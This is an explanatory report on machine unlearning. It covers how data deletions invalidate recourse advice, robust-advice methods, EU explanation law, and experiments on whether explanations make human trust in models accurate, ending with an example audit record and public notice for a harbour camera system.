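A complete chain of evidence would start with a commitment to the original model. A proof of unlearning would link that commitment to one for the new model, and every later decision and explanation would come with a proof that refers to the new commitment. If the bank used the old model for a decision, the proof for that decision would fail. The two existing systems can't yet be combined this way. Eisenhofer and colleagues commit to a model with hashes, while *ExpProof* uses a different kind of commitment, so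 the bank would also have to prove that both commitments refer to the same weights.

The harbour system is harder to verify, because the camera's counts go to the operator and nobody on the quay receives a decision to check. An inspector could compare the weights on the operator's machine with the published commitment, but that would cover only the day of the visit. Trusted hardware could sign a record of the weights each time the system loads them, which would cover the time between visits. Neither check would reveal a copy of the original model running on another computer. Eisenhofer and colleagues discuss adding proofs of secure erasure to their protocol, but they describe erasure as a difficult problem in its own right.

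## What happens to explanations already given when the model changes?

An honest bank that uses only the model it has committed to can still give advice that later fails. Suppose it scores loan applicants by multiplying their savings, in thousands of euros, by a weight of 0.50, and lends to anyone who scores at least 5. It rejects an applicant who has €8,000 and tells her she would pass with €10,200, which scores 5.10. While she saves, another customer has his data deleted, and the bank retrains its model. The weight falls to 0.48. When she returns with €10,200, she scores 4.896 and the bank rejects her again.

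The bank's explanation of the first refusal is still true, because the old model did refuse her for having too little in savings. But the bank's advice was also a prediction about a later decision, which a different model made.

Test results can go out of date in the same way. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes Bob, who sees that a model doesn't reproduce his personal information and so doesn't ask for it to be deleted. Other people's deletion requests then change the model, and the final version does reproduce his information.

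### Measuring the change

*On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues, 2022) defines two measures of how deletion affects recourse like the bank's advice.

Recourse outcome instability is the change in the score that the original advice would earn:

Δ = |f_old(x_old) − f_new(x_old)|

Here x_old is the applicant's situation after she follows the advice. Her score fell from 5.10 to 4.896, so Δ is 0.204. If the model outputs only 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal, Δ is 1 when the advice stops working and 0 when it still works.

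Recourse action instability is the distance between the old advice and the advice that the new model would give:

Φ = ‖x_old − x_new‖

If the bank again aimed for a score of 5.10, it would now tell her to save €10,625. The advice has moved by €425.

Advice can also become too demanding. If the weight had risen to 0.52, she could have stopped at €9,615, but nobody would have told her. Action instability would include the extra months of saving, but a count of failed advice would not, because following the old advice would still get her the loan.

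### Which records matter most

Suppose the bank trained its model to predict a repayment score using eleven past customers, who each had €10,000 in savings. Ten of these customers averaged 4.8 and the eleventh scored 7, so the overall average was 5.0 and the weight 0.50. When the eleventh customer has his record deleted, the average falls to 4.8 and the weight to 0.48.

For linear regression, Pawelczyk and colleagues give an upper limit on the damage that one deletion can do:

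Δ ≤ ‖x_old‖ · max ‖dᵢ‖, where dᵢ = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ · rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

X is the table of training inputs, xᵢ is one person's row in it, and dᵢ is the change in the weights when the bank deletes that row. It depends on three quantities:

- (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ is how strongly the weights respond to this person's outcome. For the eleventh customer it is 10/1,100, or about 0.009.
- rᵢ is the residual, the difference between his outcome and the model's prediction, which is 7 − 5 = 2.
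- hᵢ is the leverage, which measures how unusual his inputs are compared with everyone else's. All eleven customers had the same savings, so his leverage is only 1/11.

Together these give a change of 0.02 in the weight. Multiplying by 10.2 gives 0.204, exactly the applicant's loss. With several features, the limit can be well above the real change, because a deletion may mostly affect weights that matter little in her case.

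The most influential records therefore belong to unusual people whose outcomes the model predicts badly. The limit for action instability contains the same dᵢ, multiplied by the size of the applicant's own record and divided by the size of the weights. When the weights are small, an applicant has to change a lot to gain one point, so a slight shift in the weights can change the advice substantially.

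A single record normally matters far less than it does here. If the bank had 11,001 customers with the same savings, deleting one with the same residual would lower the weight by about 0.00002 and the applicant's score by about 0.0002, far less than her margin of 0.10. The deletion would matter only if the bank had advised her to reach almost exactly 5.

### Searching for the worst deletions

Pawelczyk and colleagues asked how much harm a few deletions could do if someone chose them to invalidate as much advice as possible. Testing every combination is impractical, since even 8,000 training records contain about 32 million pairs. The researchers prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that always solves it. Their main method builds up a set of harmful deletions one record at a time:

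1. Delete each record on its own, calculate the new weights, and count the pieces of advice that stop working.
2. Remove the record that causes the most failures.
3. Repeat with the remaining records, up to 14 deletions.

For 8,000 records, finding a harmful pair this way takes about 16,000 calculations. The search may miss the worst pair, so the true worst case could be more severe. For linear models, an exact formula gives the new weights without retraining. For some other models, the researchers used an approximation to choose the records.

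They tested the search on two main datasets, one for predicting the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students and the other for predicting whether people will repay home-equity credit. Anyone with a predicted score below the median received advice on how to rise above it. Three methods produced the advice. SCFE looks for a small change that reaches the target score, DICE looks for several different options, and CEM favours changes that resemble real data. The researchers also tested classifiers on hospital readmissions and reoffending.

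According to the paper's abstract, removing as few as two records can invalidate up to 95 per cent of the advice. But its list of contributions gives the number of records as one, and its results section gives it as five for linear models and about nine for a mathematical model of very wide neural networks. The smaller numbers may describe the most fragile combination of dataset and method, so five and nine are safer to quote. Nine records is still a tiny share of a dataset with thousands.

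The numbers are probably this small because the advice had almost no margin. The researchers gave no weight to the effort of following it, and the software by default stops searching as soon as it finds a change that works. Much of the advice therefore probably took people just above the threshold, where a very small fall in everyone's scores would invalidate nearly all of it. Giving each person a small safety margin and running the same search again would show how much of the 95 per cent depends on the lack of margin.

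Another possible remedy is to leave the most influential records out of training. The researchers removed the 15 most harmful records, retrained and searched again, but this lowered the failure rate by at most 6 percentage points, presumably because other records then became the most influential. The remedy could also cause social harm, because a bank that excludes the records of unusual customers who defy its predictions will learn less about people like them.

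### Are real deletions like this?

The 95 per cent figure describes deletions that someone chose to cause harm. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that these were always much more effective than random deletions. In one test on a neural network with 10,000 hidden units, deleting the chosen records invalidated up to 30 percentage points more of the advice than deleting random ones. Linear models were more fragile than the others in the worst case but slightly more robust to random deletions.

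Real requests probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Most customers don't know how much their records influence a model, and few would care about invalidating a stranger's advice. But whether they ask for deletion may depend on whether they repaid their loans. If customers who have repaid are the most likely to close their accounts and ask for deletion, the bank will mostly lose records of repaid loans. The model's weight on savings might then fall a little with each request, as it did when the eleventh customer left. If customers who defaulted make most of the requests, the weight might rise instead.

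Deletion requests can also influence one another. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* points out that people may see the results of earlier updates before deciding whether to have their own data deleted. A bank that estimates failure rates by deleting random records would miss this effect, so it should also replay its past requests in the order they arrived.

### Advice that survives deletion

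Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation and the Right to be Forgotten*, designed a method called ROCERF, which gives applicants advice that should still work after any k deletions. With the acceptance threshold set at zero, it looks for

the smallest ‖x − x₀‖ such that f_w(x) ≥ 0 for every model f_w trained without k of the n records.

Here x₀ is the applicant's present situation and x is the situation the bank advises her to reach. Training every possible model would take far too long, so ROCERF estimates how much each deletion would change her score and adds the estimates together. The worst set of k deletions is then simply the k records with the most negative estimates, and the whole list of conditions reduces to one:

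f(x) + (1/n) · (sum of the k lowest values of β(x)ᵀH⁻¹gᵢ) ≥ δ

The gradient gᵢ measures how record i's loss changes with the weights, H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the current weights, and β(x) measures how much the applicant's score depends on each weight. The margin δ allows for errors in the estimates.

The eleven-customer bank shows why the margin matters. Suppose it wants its advice to survive any three deletions, and its three best outcomes are 7, 5.8 and 5.5. ROCERF's formula estimates that losing these three would lower the weight from 0.50 to 0.47, so with no margin (δ = 0) the bank would advise the applicant to save €10,640. But retraining on the other eight customers gives a weight of about 0.459. With €10,640 saved, she would score 4.88 and the bank would refuse her, because she would need about €10,900. Losing three of eleven customers is extreme, and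 with thousands of records the error would be tiny.

For regularised logistic regression, a common linear classifier, Krishna and colleagues prove that with a suitable δ the advice stays valid after any k deletions, provided that such advice exists. The extra effort required of the applicant is at most k·C/(n‖θ‖), where θ is the model's weights and C is a constant that doesn't depend on n. They conclude that this extra effort vanishes when the training set is very large and the number of deletions is relatively small. But a bank with ten times as many customers will probably receive about ten times as many deletion requests, which would leave k/n, and therefore that part of the bound, unchanged.

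### Testing the advice and its cost

Krishna and colleagues tested ROCERF on credit records for 1,000 people (German Credit), census-style records for 48,842 people (Adult), and records of 18,876 American defendants released on bail (COMPAS). They deleted a random 0.5 to 5 per cent of the training data, retrained the model, and checked how much of the advice still worked, repeating this 100 times for each percentage. They compared ROCERF with SCFE, with C-CHVAE, which keeps its advice close to realistic data, and with ROAR, which gives advice that should still work after small changes in a model's weights.

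With logistic regression, ROCERF's advice worked every time in almost all tests, even though the researchers had set k at only 0.5 per cent of the training data. SCFE's advice failed much more often than any other method's, even after they deleted just 0.5 per cent of the data. So ordinary advice can also fail after random deletions, although 0.5 per cent of a large dataset is many more records than the two or five in the worst-case search.

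The average cost is the distance between the applicant's present situation and the one the bank advises her to reach:

| Dataset and model | SCFE | ROAR | C-CHVAE | ROCERF | ROCERF's extra cost over SCFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, logistic | 0.82 | 1.45 | 8.51 | 1.35 | 65% |
| COMPAS, logistic | 0.78 | 1.08 | 5.93 | 0.87 | 12% |
| Adult, logistic | 1.04 | 1.07 | 3.79 | 1.14 | 10% |
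| German Credit, neural network | 1.18 | 3.84 | 4.45 | 2.76 | 134% |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.97 | 1.09 | 5.98 | 3.07 | 216% |
| Adult, neural network | 1.00 | 4.07 | 8.83 | 4.06 | 306% |

If savings were the only thing an applicant could change, a 65 per cent greater distance would mean saving €3,300 instead of €2,000. The actual distances combine many features, so they don't translate directly into money or time. ROCERF's printed objective also doesn't rule out changes a person can't make, such as becoming younger, whereas Pawelczyk and colleagues restrict their advice to admissible changes.

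For logistic regression, requiring people to change 10 or 12 per cent more seems reasonable for advice that keeps working. The case for ROCERF is weaker with neural networks, where its advice required two to four times as much change as SCFE's. On COMPAS, ROCERF clearly worked best, but its advice required nearly three times as much change as ROAR's. On Adult, the two methods performed about equally well. On German Credit, all the methods' advice worked after the larger deletions, but only 27 people in that test needed advice, and the researchers suspect that the model had changed so much that it now accepted them all.

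The neural-network results also lack a control for random variation in training. The tests with no deletions used the original network, not one retrained on the same data with a new seed, so some of the advice that failed might have failed after any retraining.

The experiments don't test the guarantee. The proof relies on a suitable margin, but the researchers set δ to zero throughout. They also deleted records at random, while the guarantee concerns the worst possible deletions. Applying the search by Pawelczyk and colleagues to ROCERF's advice would be a much harder test.

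### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people both rights that conflict here. Article 17 lets them have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal ground for using it. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that continuing to use a model that relies on deleted data could be illegal. Article 17 gives no rights to an applicant whose advice fails because someone else had their data erased.

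Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people who are subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

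The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. Its main purpose is to let her express her point of view and contest the decision. The judges added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is close to recourse, but it concerns the decision already made. The bank's statement that €10,200 would have been enough is an explanation of this kind, and it remains true of the old model after an update.

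A model update can make such an explanation harder to check. In the Austrian proceedings, a court-appointed expert said the firm should also provide a list of scores from the six months before and after the woman's assessment, all calculated by the same rule. If the firm had changed its model during that year, the new model's scores would not help her check the old explanation. A bank that destroys its old model after a deletion request has a similar problem if an applicant later contests her refusal. The bank could still keep her own data, her score and the explanation. If it had also given her an *ExpProof* proof, she could still check the old explanation against the old commitment.

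The EU's AI Act separately gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems the right, under Article 86, to ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These systems include those that assess creditworthiness. This right also concerns a decision already taken.

When Article 86 takes practical effect is less clear. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act's timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in preparing standards and national oversight. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the rules that classify credit scoring and similar uses as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit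 assessment among the uses whose obligations the EU postponed. Article 86 therefore appears to be in force already, but a bank could argue that the law doesn't classify its credit model as high-risk until December 2027.

None of these provisions requires a provider to renew an explanation after it updates its model. Under the GDPR's recitals, people should be able to exercise their right of access "at reasonable intervals", so the applicant could ask again. But she would have to know that something had changed, and the bank may have made no new decision to explain until she reapplies. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, changes to the GDPR were under discussion but not yet law when the amended AI Act took effect.

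### Expiry dates, honoured advice and notices

A bank can do more than the law requires. The options differ mainly in who pays when the model changes. The table applies them to the applicant who was told to save €10,200:

| Practice | If the weight falls to 0.48 | If the weight rises to 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Put an expiry date on the advice, with no promise | The bank refuses her at €10,200, even before the date | She keeps saving after €9,615 |
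| Honour the advice until a stated date | The bank accepts her at €10,200 until that date | She keeps saving after €9,615 |
| Notify her of the change | She learns that she needs at least €10,417 | She learns that she can stop at €9,615 |
| Build in a larger margin, with advice to save €10,640 | The bank accepts her at €10,640 | She saves €1,025 more than she needs to |

An expiry date warns the applicant that the advice won't last for ever, but it doesn't protect her if the advice fails sooner. To choose a sensible date, the bank could test all its outstanding advice after every update and record how much still works. Suppose 2 per cent of the advice still working fails each month. After two months 96 per cent would still work, but after eleven months only 80 per cent would. A bank that wanted at least 95 per cent to work would have to set an expiry date of two months. The applicant needs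 eleven months to save another €2,200 at €200 a month, so her advice would expire before she could follow it.

Honouring the advice gives her the protection she needs, and the bank doesn't have to keep using its old model. It only has to record that it will accept her with €10,200 by a certain date, provided the rest of her application hasn't got worse. However, the bank will sometimes lend to people whom the new model would narrowly reject, as it would here by accepting a score of 4.896 instead of 5. This would cost the bank more after a major update, such as one made in a recession, so it would have to limit how long the promise lasts. It should also say in advance when it won't keep the promise, for instance if it finds that the old model relied on fraudulent records.

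Notification is less generous, but it can save people wasted effort. The bank needs to calculate only one new score for each piece of outstanding advice, then write to the people whose advice has failed or become too demanding. A notice may still arrive too late, and Pawelczyk and colleagues note that failed advice is especially harmful to people who have already spent considerable effort or money following it. The bank would also have to keep contact details and financial data for applicants it has rejected, some of whom may want it to delete that information. The notice also has to make clear which advice has changed.

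Renewed advice can also reveal something about the person whose data the bank deleted. The applicant first heard that she needed €10,200 for a score of 5.10, and later €10,625, so she can work out that the weight fell from 0.50 to 0.48. If she also knew that the bank had trained its model on eleven customers with €10,000 each, she could calculate the deleted customer's outcome: 11 × 5.0 − 10 × 4.8 = 7. With thousands of records, rounding the advice to the nearest €100 would hide a single deletion like this one. People who never asked for deletion may also be at risk. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few participants can use deletion requests to reconstruct almost all the training data, even when the provider retrains perfectly.

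A larger margin, such as the one ROCERF calculates, makes most notices unnecessary, but it requires every applicant to do more, whether or not the model changes. The bank chooses when to update its model and can spread the cost of a few borderline loans over all its customers. A rejected applicant can do neither, so it is fairer for the bank to honour its advice for as long as an applicant would reasonably need to follow it, and to notify her if the requirement falls in the meantime. A modest margin would still be useful, because the bank would have to make fewer exceptions to its new model.

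## What should developers and end users be shown, and does it make their trust accurate?

The applicant who learns that €10,200 will no longer get her a loan must decide whether to believe the bank's new figure. Her trust is accurate if she believes sound explanations and doubts unsound ones. In several experiments, explanations raised people's trust without making it more accurate. No published experiment appears to have tested whether explanations of unlearning have the same effect.

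### Telling accurate trust from more trust

Suppose a model advises people on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, people follow it in 72 of the 80 cases where it is right and 8 of the 20 where it is wrong. With explanations, those numbers rise to 76 and 18. In this invented example, people follow the model 94 times instead of 80, but they make only 78 correct decisions instead of 84 because they almost stop overriding its mistakes. A survey could mislead by reporting only that trust had risen, so an experiment has to include cases where the model is wrong and count them separately.

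Researchers also measure how well people understand a model. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) mentions work in which participants used an explanation to predict a system's output, or said whether the output would change if the input did. Doing well on such tasks doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues) describes an experiment in which people found it easier to predict the outputs of models with few inputs but were no more willing to follow those models' predictions. Showing people too much of a model's workings could even overload them with detail and make them follow its mistakes.

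A regulator relies on the harbour operator's heatmaps when it closes the case. Its trust is accurate if it would close the case when the model had unlearned the data and keep it open otherwise. The person on the quay gets no advice to follow or override, so the useful measure of her trust is whether she can tell a sound assurance from a false one.

### Explanations with no content

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether an explanation has to contain any information to affect users' trust. They gave 30 people with IT backgrounds a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least. The app recommended salad for lunch.

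Ten participants saw no explanations. Another ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten saw real ones, which described how the app used age, weight and height to work out calories, and how certain each recommendation was.

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
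| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

More people felt they had understood the algorithm after reading the empty explanations than after reading the real ones. The groups were very small, so the salad result could be due to chance. If four of the twenty people in the first two groups would have chosen salad anyway, all four would land in the same group about 9 per cent of the time. The difference in stated trust is harder to attribute to chance. Eiband and colleagues recommend that future studies compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the content had any effect.

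Empty or unfaithful explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants who received plausible explanations that were not faithful to the AI model were less likely to follow its predictions. Participants tended to rely on their own intuition. Readers of an unlearning notice may be less able to question a bad explanation, because few people have any intuition about what a neural network retains.

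### Leaving out what readers object to

Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that their participants would reject, then explained it in a way that won their approval. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use when advising judges on bail. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender, ignored the two facts the students wanted, and was right about 83 per cent of defendants in the test data.

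They also made three lists of if-then rules that reproduced nearly all of the model's decisions. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the lists and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Includes race and gender | Includes jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
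| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First list | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second list | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third list | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had about ten students, so 9.1 per cent is presumably one student in eleven, but the difference was still striking. Almost everyone rejected the model when the explanations included race and gender, and most accepted it when the explanations left them out. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but many trusted the model anyway. The lists could leave out race and still match the model because other facts about a defendant can stand in for it.

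Someone checking an unlearned model is likely to read its explanation in the same way, by looking for the information that should have been removed. A list of rules that doesn't mention people, or a heatmap that doesn't highlight them, would satisfy that reader even if the model still used or stored the information.

The six remaining students could choose which explanations to see, such as those showing how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result supports giving outsiders a say in which inputs they see.

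People can also distrust a good model because its explanation looks odd. In an image-classification experiment, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, 2019) found that participants underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, whatever its actual accuracy. If the harbour counter recognises vans partly by warm patches on the quay, an operator who publishes faithful heatmaps may lose readers' trust because the heatmaps look odd.

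Combining a fluent explanation with attribution scores may not make trust more accurate either. Aziz compared a bare hate-speech classification with three kinds of explanation written by a GPT model. Participants rated all three kinds as more plausible, faithful and trustworthy than the bare classification. One kind also used attribution scores for how much each word contributed to the classification. Adding the scores raised participants' ratings of faithfulness by about 0.17 on a five-point scale, but did not make participants better at recognising which explanations were faithful. The thesis had only eight participants, so it is weak evidence on its own, but its results agree with the earlier experiments.

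### Specialists misread explanations too

Kaur and colleagues tested whether developers are less likely to misread explanations because they know how models work. They gave each of 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset about people's incomes, a trained model and one of two interpretability tools. One tool displayed a model that adds up a separate effect for each input. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

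The researchers had built four faults into the data. One was that they had changed the age of some high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed this. Three noticed that two columns recorded the same information, three noticed badly chosen categories, and one noticed that the same employer appeared under several names. In total, participants made 11 of a possible 44 detections, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. The participants still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

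One participant ran a statistical test on the age data, found the same pattern as in the SHAP chart, and took this as confirmation that nothing was wrong. Both results came from the same altered data, so comparing them could not reveal the fault. A developer who checks an unlearned model with two related explainers can make the same mistake.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to mention suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment. Across all the groups, about two thirds of participants thought the model was ready, 14.2 per cent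 were neutral and 18.3 per cent gave low ratings for readiness.

A developer's record has to state which checks failed, because a specialist can't be expected to find what is wrong with the charts just by looking at them.

### Updates that break expectations

People who work with a model learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Online workers inspected 150 objects with help from an AI called Marvin. For each object, they could work out the answer themselves at no gain or loss, or accept Marvin's verdict, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, and its mistakes followed a rule workers could learn, such as getting every blue square wrong.

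After 75 objects, some workers received an update that made Marvin right 85 per cent of the time. For one group, the update introduced no new kinds of mistake, and the workers did better. For another, Marvin began making mistakes on objects it had previously got right, and the workers did worse than people whose Marvin had never changed, even though the updated Marvin was more accurate.

The payments show how this can happen. A worker who has learned the original rule accepts 80 of every 100 verdicts, all of them right, and earns $3.20. Suppose the updated Marvin makes only 15 mistakes per 100 objects, but all on objects where she has learned to trust it. She accepts its verdicts on the same 80 objects, of which 65 are right and 15 wrong, and earns $2.60 minus $2.40, or 20 cents.

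Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model gets right

If the old harbour counter was right on 1,000 frames and the unlearned one is right on 940 of those, C is 0.94. A developer can calculate this without any explainer. The correct answers must exclude people, since the unlearned counter should no longer count them.

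In tests on real data, Bansal and colleagues trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000. The new models were better overall, but C, the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new one also got right, was often low. It was 0.66 for one credit-risk model and only 0.40 for one that predicted deaths in hospital. The second figure is hard to reconcile with an improvement, because if the old model was right 70 per cent of the time, a C of 0.40 would limit the new one to 58 per cent. The researchers report ranking quality rather than accuracy, so the way they turned the models' outputs into yes-or-no predictions may explain the discrepancy. Most unlearning also changes a model less than adding 4,800 training examples does.

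They propose training the new model with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old model got right:

L_c = L + λ·D

L is the ordinary training loss, D is the loss on those cases only, and λ sets the weight on D. A developer who uses this for unlearning must leave the forget set out of D. Otherwise the penalty would reward the model for keeping the answers it is supposed to lose.

An update can also change the explanations without changing the advice. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, recruited online workers to decide whether mushrooms were poisonous and whether borrowers would default on loans. Halfway through, the researchers updated the AI. Every group got the same recommendations, but how closely the new explanations resembled the old ones varied between groups.

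Wang and Yin found that participants noticed when the explanations changed, but found no reliable evidence that this affected how often participants followed the AI. In the loan task, where participants had some knowledge of their own, their reported trust and satisfaction did change, depending on whether the new explanations fitted that knowledge better or worse than the old ones had.

For the harbour operator, a survey showing greater trust after unlearning would be poor evidence that the network had stopped detecting people. Heatmaps that highlight only vans match what readers expect of a vehicle counter, so they might raise trust even if the network still detected people.

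### The missing experiment

Ahsan and colleagues describe their before-and-after graph measurements as "human-readable" evidence of forgetting, but they report no test with readers. Researchers could test this directly by showing people models and asking whether they have forgotten, when the researchers already know the answer.

Suppose a model identifies people from photographs, and one woman has asked the company to remove hers. The researchers prepare three versions:

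- a retrained reference, which has never seen her photographs
- the unchanged original model
- a partly unlearned model, which no longer names her, but from which a probe identifies her far more often than it does from the retrained reference.

Each participant sees evidence about one version, without knowing which, and answers the question "Could someone still use this model to recognise her?" If the researchers instead asked whether the model had changed, "yes" would be correct for the partly unlearned version, and they would miss the misunderstanding they were looking for.

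The false reassurance rate is the share of judgments about models that have not forgotten in which the participant says that they have:

false reassurance rate = "forgotten" verdicts on the unchanged and partly unlearned models / all verdicts on those two models

Here are invented results for three kinds of evidence, with 100 participants for each combination of evidence and model. The middle columns give the number who said the model had forgotten.

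| Evidence shown | Retrained | Unchanged | Partly unlearned | False reassurance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that the company has removed her data | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70% |
| Heatmaps from before and after | 90 | 15 | 80 | 47.5% |
| Heatmaps, baselines and probe results | 84 | 5 | 35 | 20% |

The statement is the empty explanation that Eiband and colleagues recommend as a baseline. It is the same for all three models, so any difference between them would be due to chance.

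The heatmaps lower the overall rate of false reassurance from 70 to 47.5 per cent, but all of the improvement comes from the unchanged model, whose heatmaps still highlight her face. For the partly unlearned model, the rate rises from 70 to 80 per cent. The researchers should therefore report results for each model separately as well as together.

Suppose that half the models a regulator sees are retrained and half are partly unlearned. After reading the heatmaps, people would say "forgotten" for 90 of every 100 retrained models and 80 of every 100 partly unlearned ones. Those judgements would be right in 90 of 170 cases, or 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if people saw only the statement. With the baselines and probe results, they would be right in 84 of 119 cases, or 71 per cent.

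But the fuller evidence also leads more people to doubt a model that really has forgotten (16, compared with 10 who see only the heatmaps). Evidence that made people suspicious of everything would score well in an experiment that reported only false reassurance.

Larger groups would also give more precise results. A result of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way with 100 participants, but about 25 with ten, as in the bail and nutrition experiments. The researchers should also train several models of each kind, because a single partly unlearned model might have unusually clean heatmaps by chance. Another group could choose its own test photographs, to check whether the result from the six law students can be replicated.

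### The developer's record

Even without results from such an experiment, a developer can avoid the mistakes that earlier experiments exposed. A detailed record lets an auditor or a later developer repeat the checks. Ahsan and colleagues set a good example by publishing their settings, including the learning rate and the random seeds.

Here is what the harbour operator's record might contain. The coverage values for single models come from the published harbour experiments, and everything else is invented.

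| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4.2 no longer adds people to its count. We do not claim that the network has lost all information about people. |
| Model versions | Original 4.1, unlearned 4.2 and five retrained references, with a cryptographic commitment to each model's weights and the dates when 4.1 and 4.2 were in service. |
| Change | We added noise to the image-processing layers, then trained for three passes on labels that exclude people. We kept the images. |
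| Explainer settings | SIDU, last convolutional layer, on 2,000 daytime frames that we drew at random before unlearning. We also ran Grad-CAM, which showed a smaller change. |
| Baselines | Coverage of people (×10⁻³): original 3.977, unlearned 1.989, main retrained reference 1.223, range over five references 1.1 to 1.4. The original compared with itself shows no change. |
| Failed checks | Coverage of people lies outside the range of the references. Coverage of vehicles and bicycles is 7.632, compared with 3.299 in the main reference. A probe detects whether a person is in view in 88% of frames, compared with 71% for the references. Version 4.2 still counted a person in 14 of the 2,000 frames. |
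| New errors | Version 4.2 miscounts 60 of 1,000 frames that 4.1 counted correctly. Most of them show bicycles. |
| Untested inputs | Night, fog, dense crowds and other cameras. We have not tested whether further training restores the ability to count people. |

The claim comes first because the same measurements can support one claim and contradict another. Coverage of people has fallen by half, which supports the claim that the counter now uses its images differently. But the probe is 17 points more accurate on version 4.2 than on the references, which would contradict any claim that information about people was gone.

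Selective reporting is harder if the operator records when it chose the frames and which other explainers it ran. The entry for new errors is mainly for staff who use the counts, because someone who has learned that the counter is reliable for bicycles needs to know that it no longer is.

### The notice for users

A person on the quay has little use for a coverage value. She needs to know what the operator removed, how it checked, what may remain and whom she can ask. An invented notice based on the same record might read:

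> The cameras on this quay count vehicles and bicycles. On 3 March we changed the software so that it should no longer count people. The cameras still film you, and we keep the images. We tested the new software on 2,000 daytime images, and it still counted a person in 14 of them. We have not tested it at night. The software can still pick up signs that a person is in view, and someone with a copy of it might be able to make it count people again. The screen outside the harbour office shows the current count, which should not change when you walk past. You can ask questions or ask to see the full test record at the harbour office. If you are not satisfied with the answer, you can complain to the data protection authority.

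The notice says early on that the cameras still film people, because a reader could easily take "no longer counts people" to mean that filming has stopped. It also avoids the word "forgotten", which would suggest more than the operator has shown.

The notice contains no heatmap, because she couldn't check one and it might only make the notice more convincing, as the empty sentences did for the nutrition app. If the experiment with the three models showed that heatmaps helped people like her tell the models apart, the operator would have a good reason to include one.

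The screen gives her something she can check in a few seconds. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* reports five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Their overreliance on it varied with the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation, and the amount of money at stake. The paper suggests that explanations in other experiments may have failed to help because they didn't make the AI's answers easy enough to check. Walking past the screen is an easy check, but it covers only one person at one moment, and the operator controls what the screen displays.

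The operator should show the notice to a few dozen people before posting it, and ask whether someone could still use the software to count people. The correct answer is "possibly". If most say no, the notice has falsely reassured them, and the operator should rewrite it even if every sentence in it is true.
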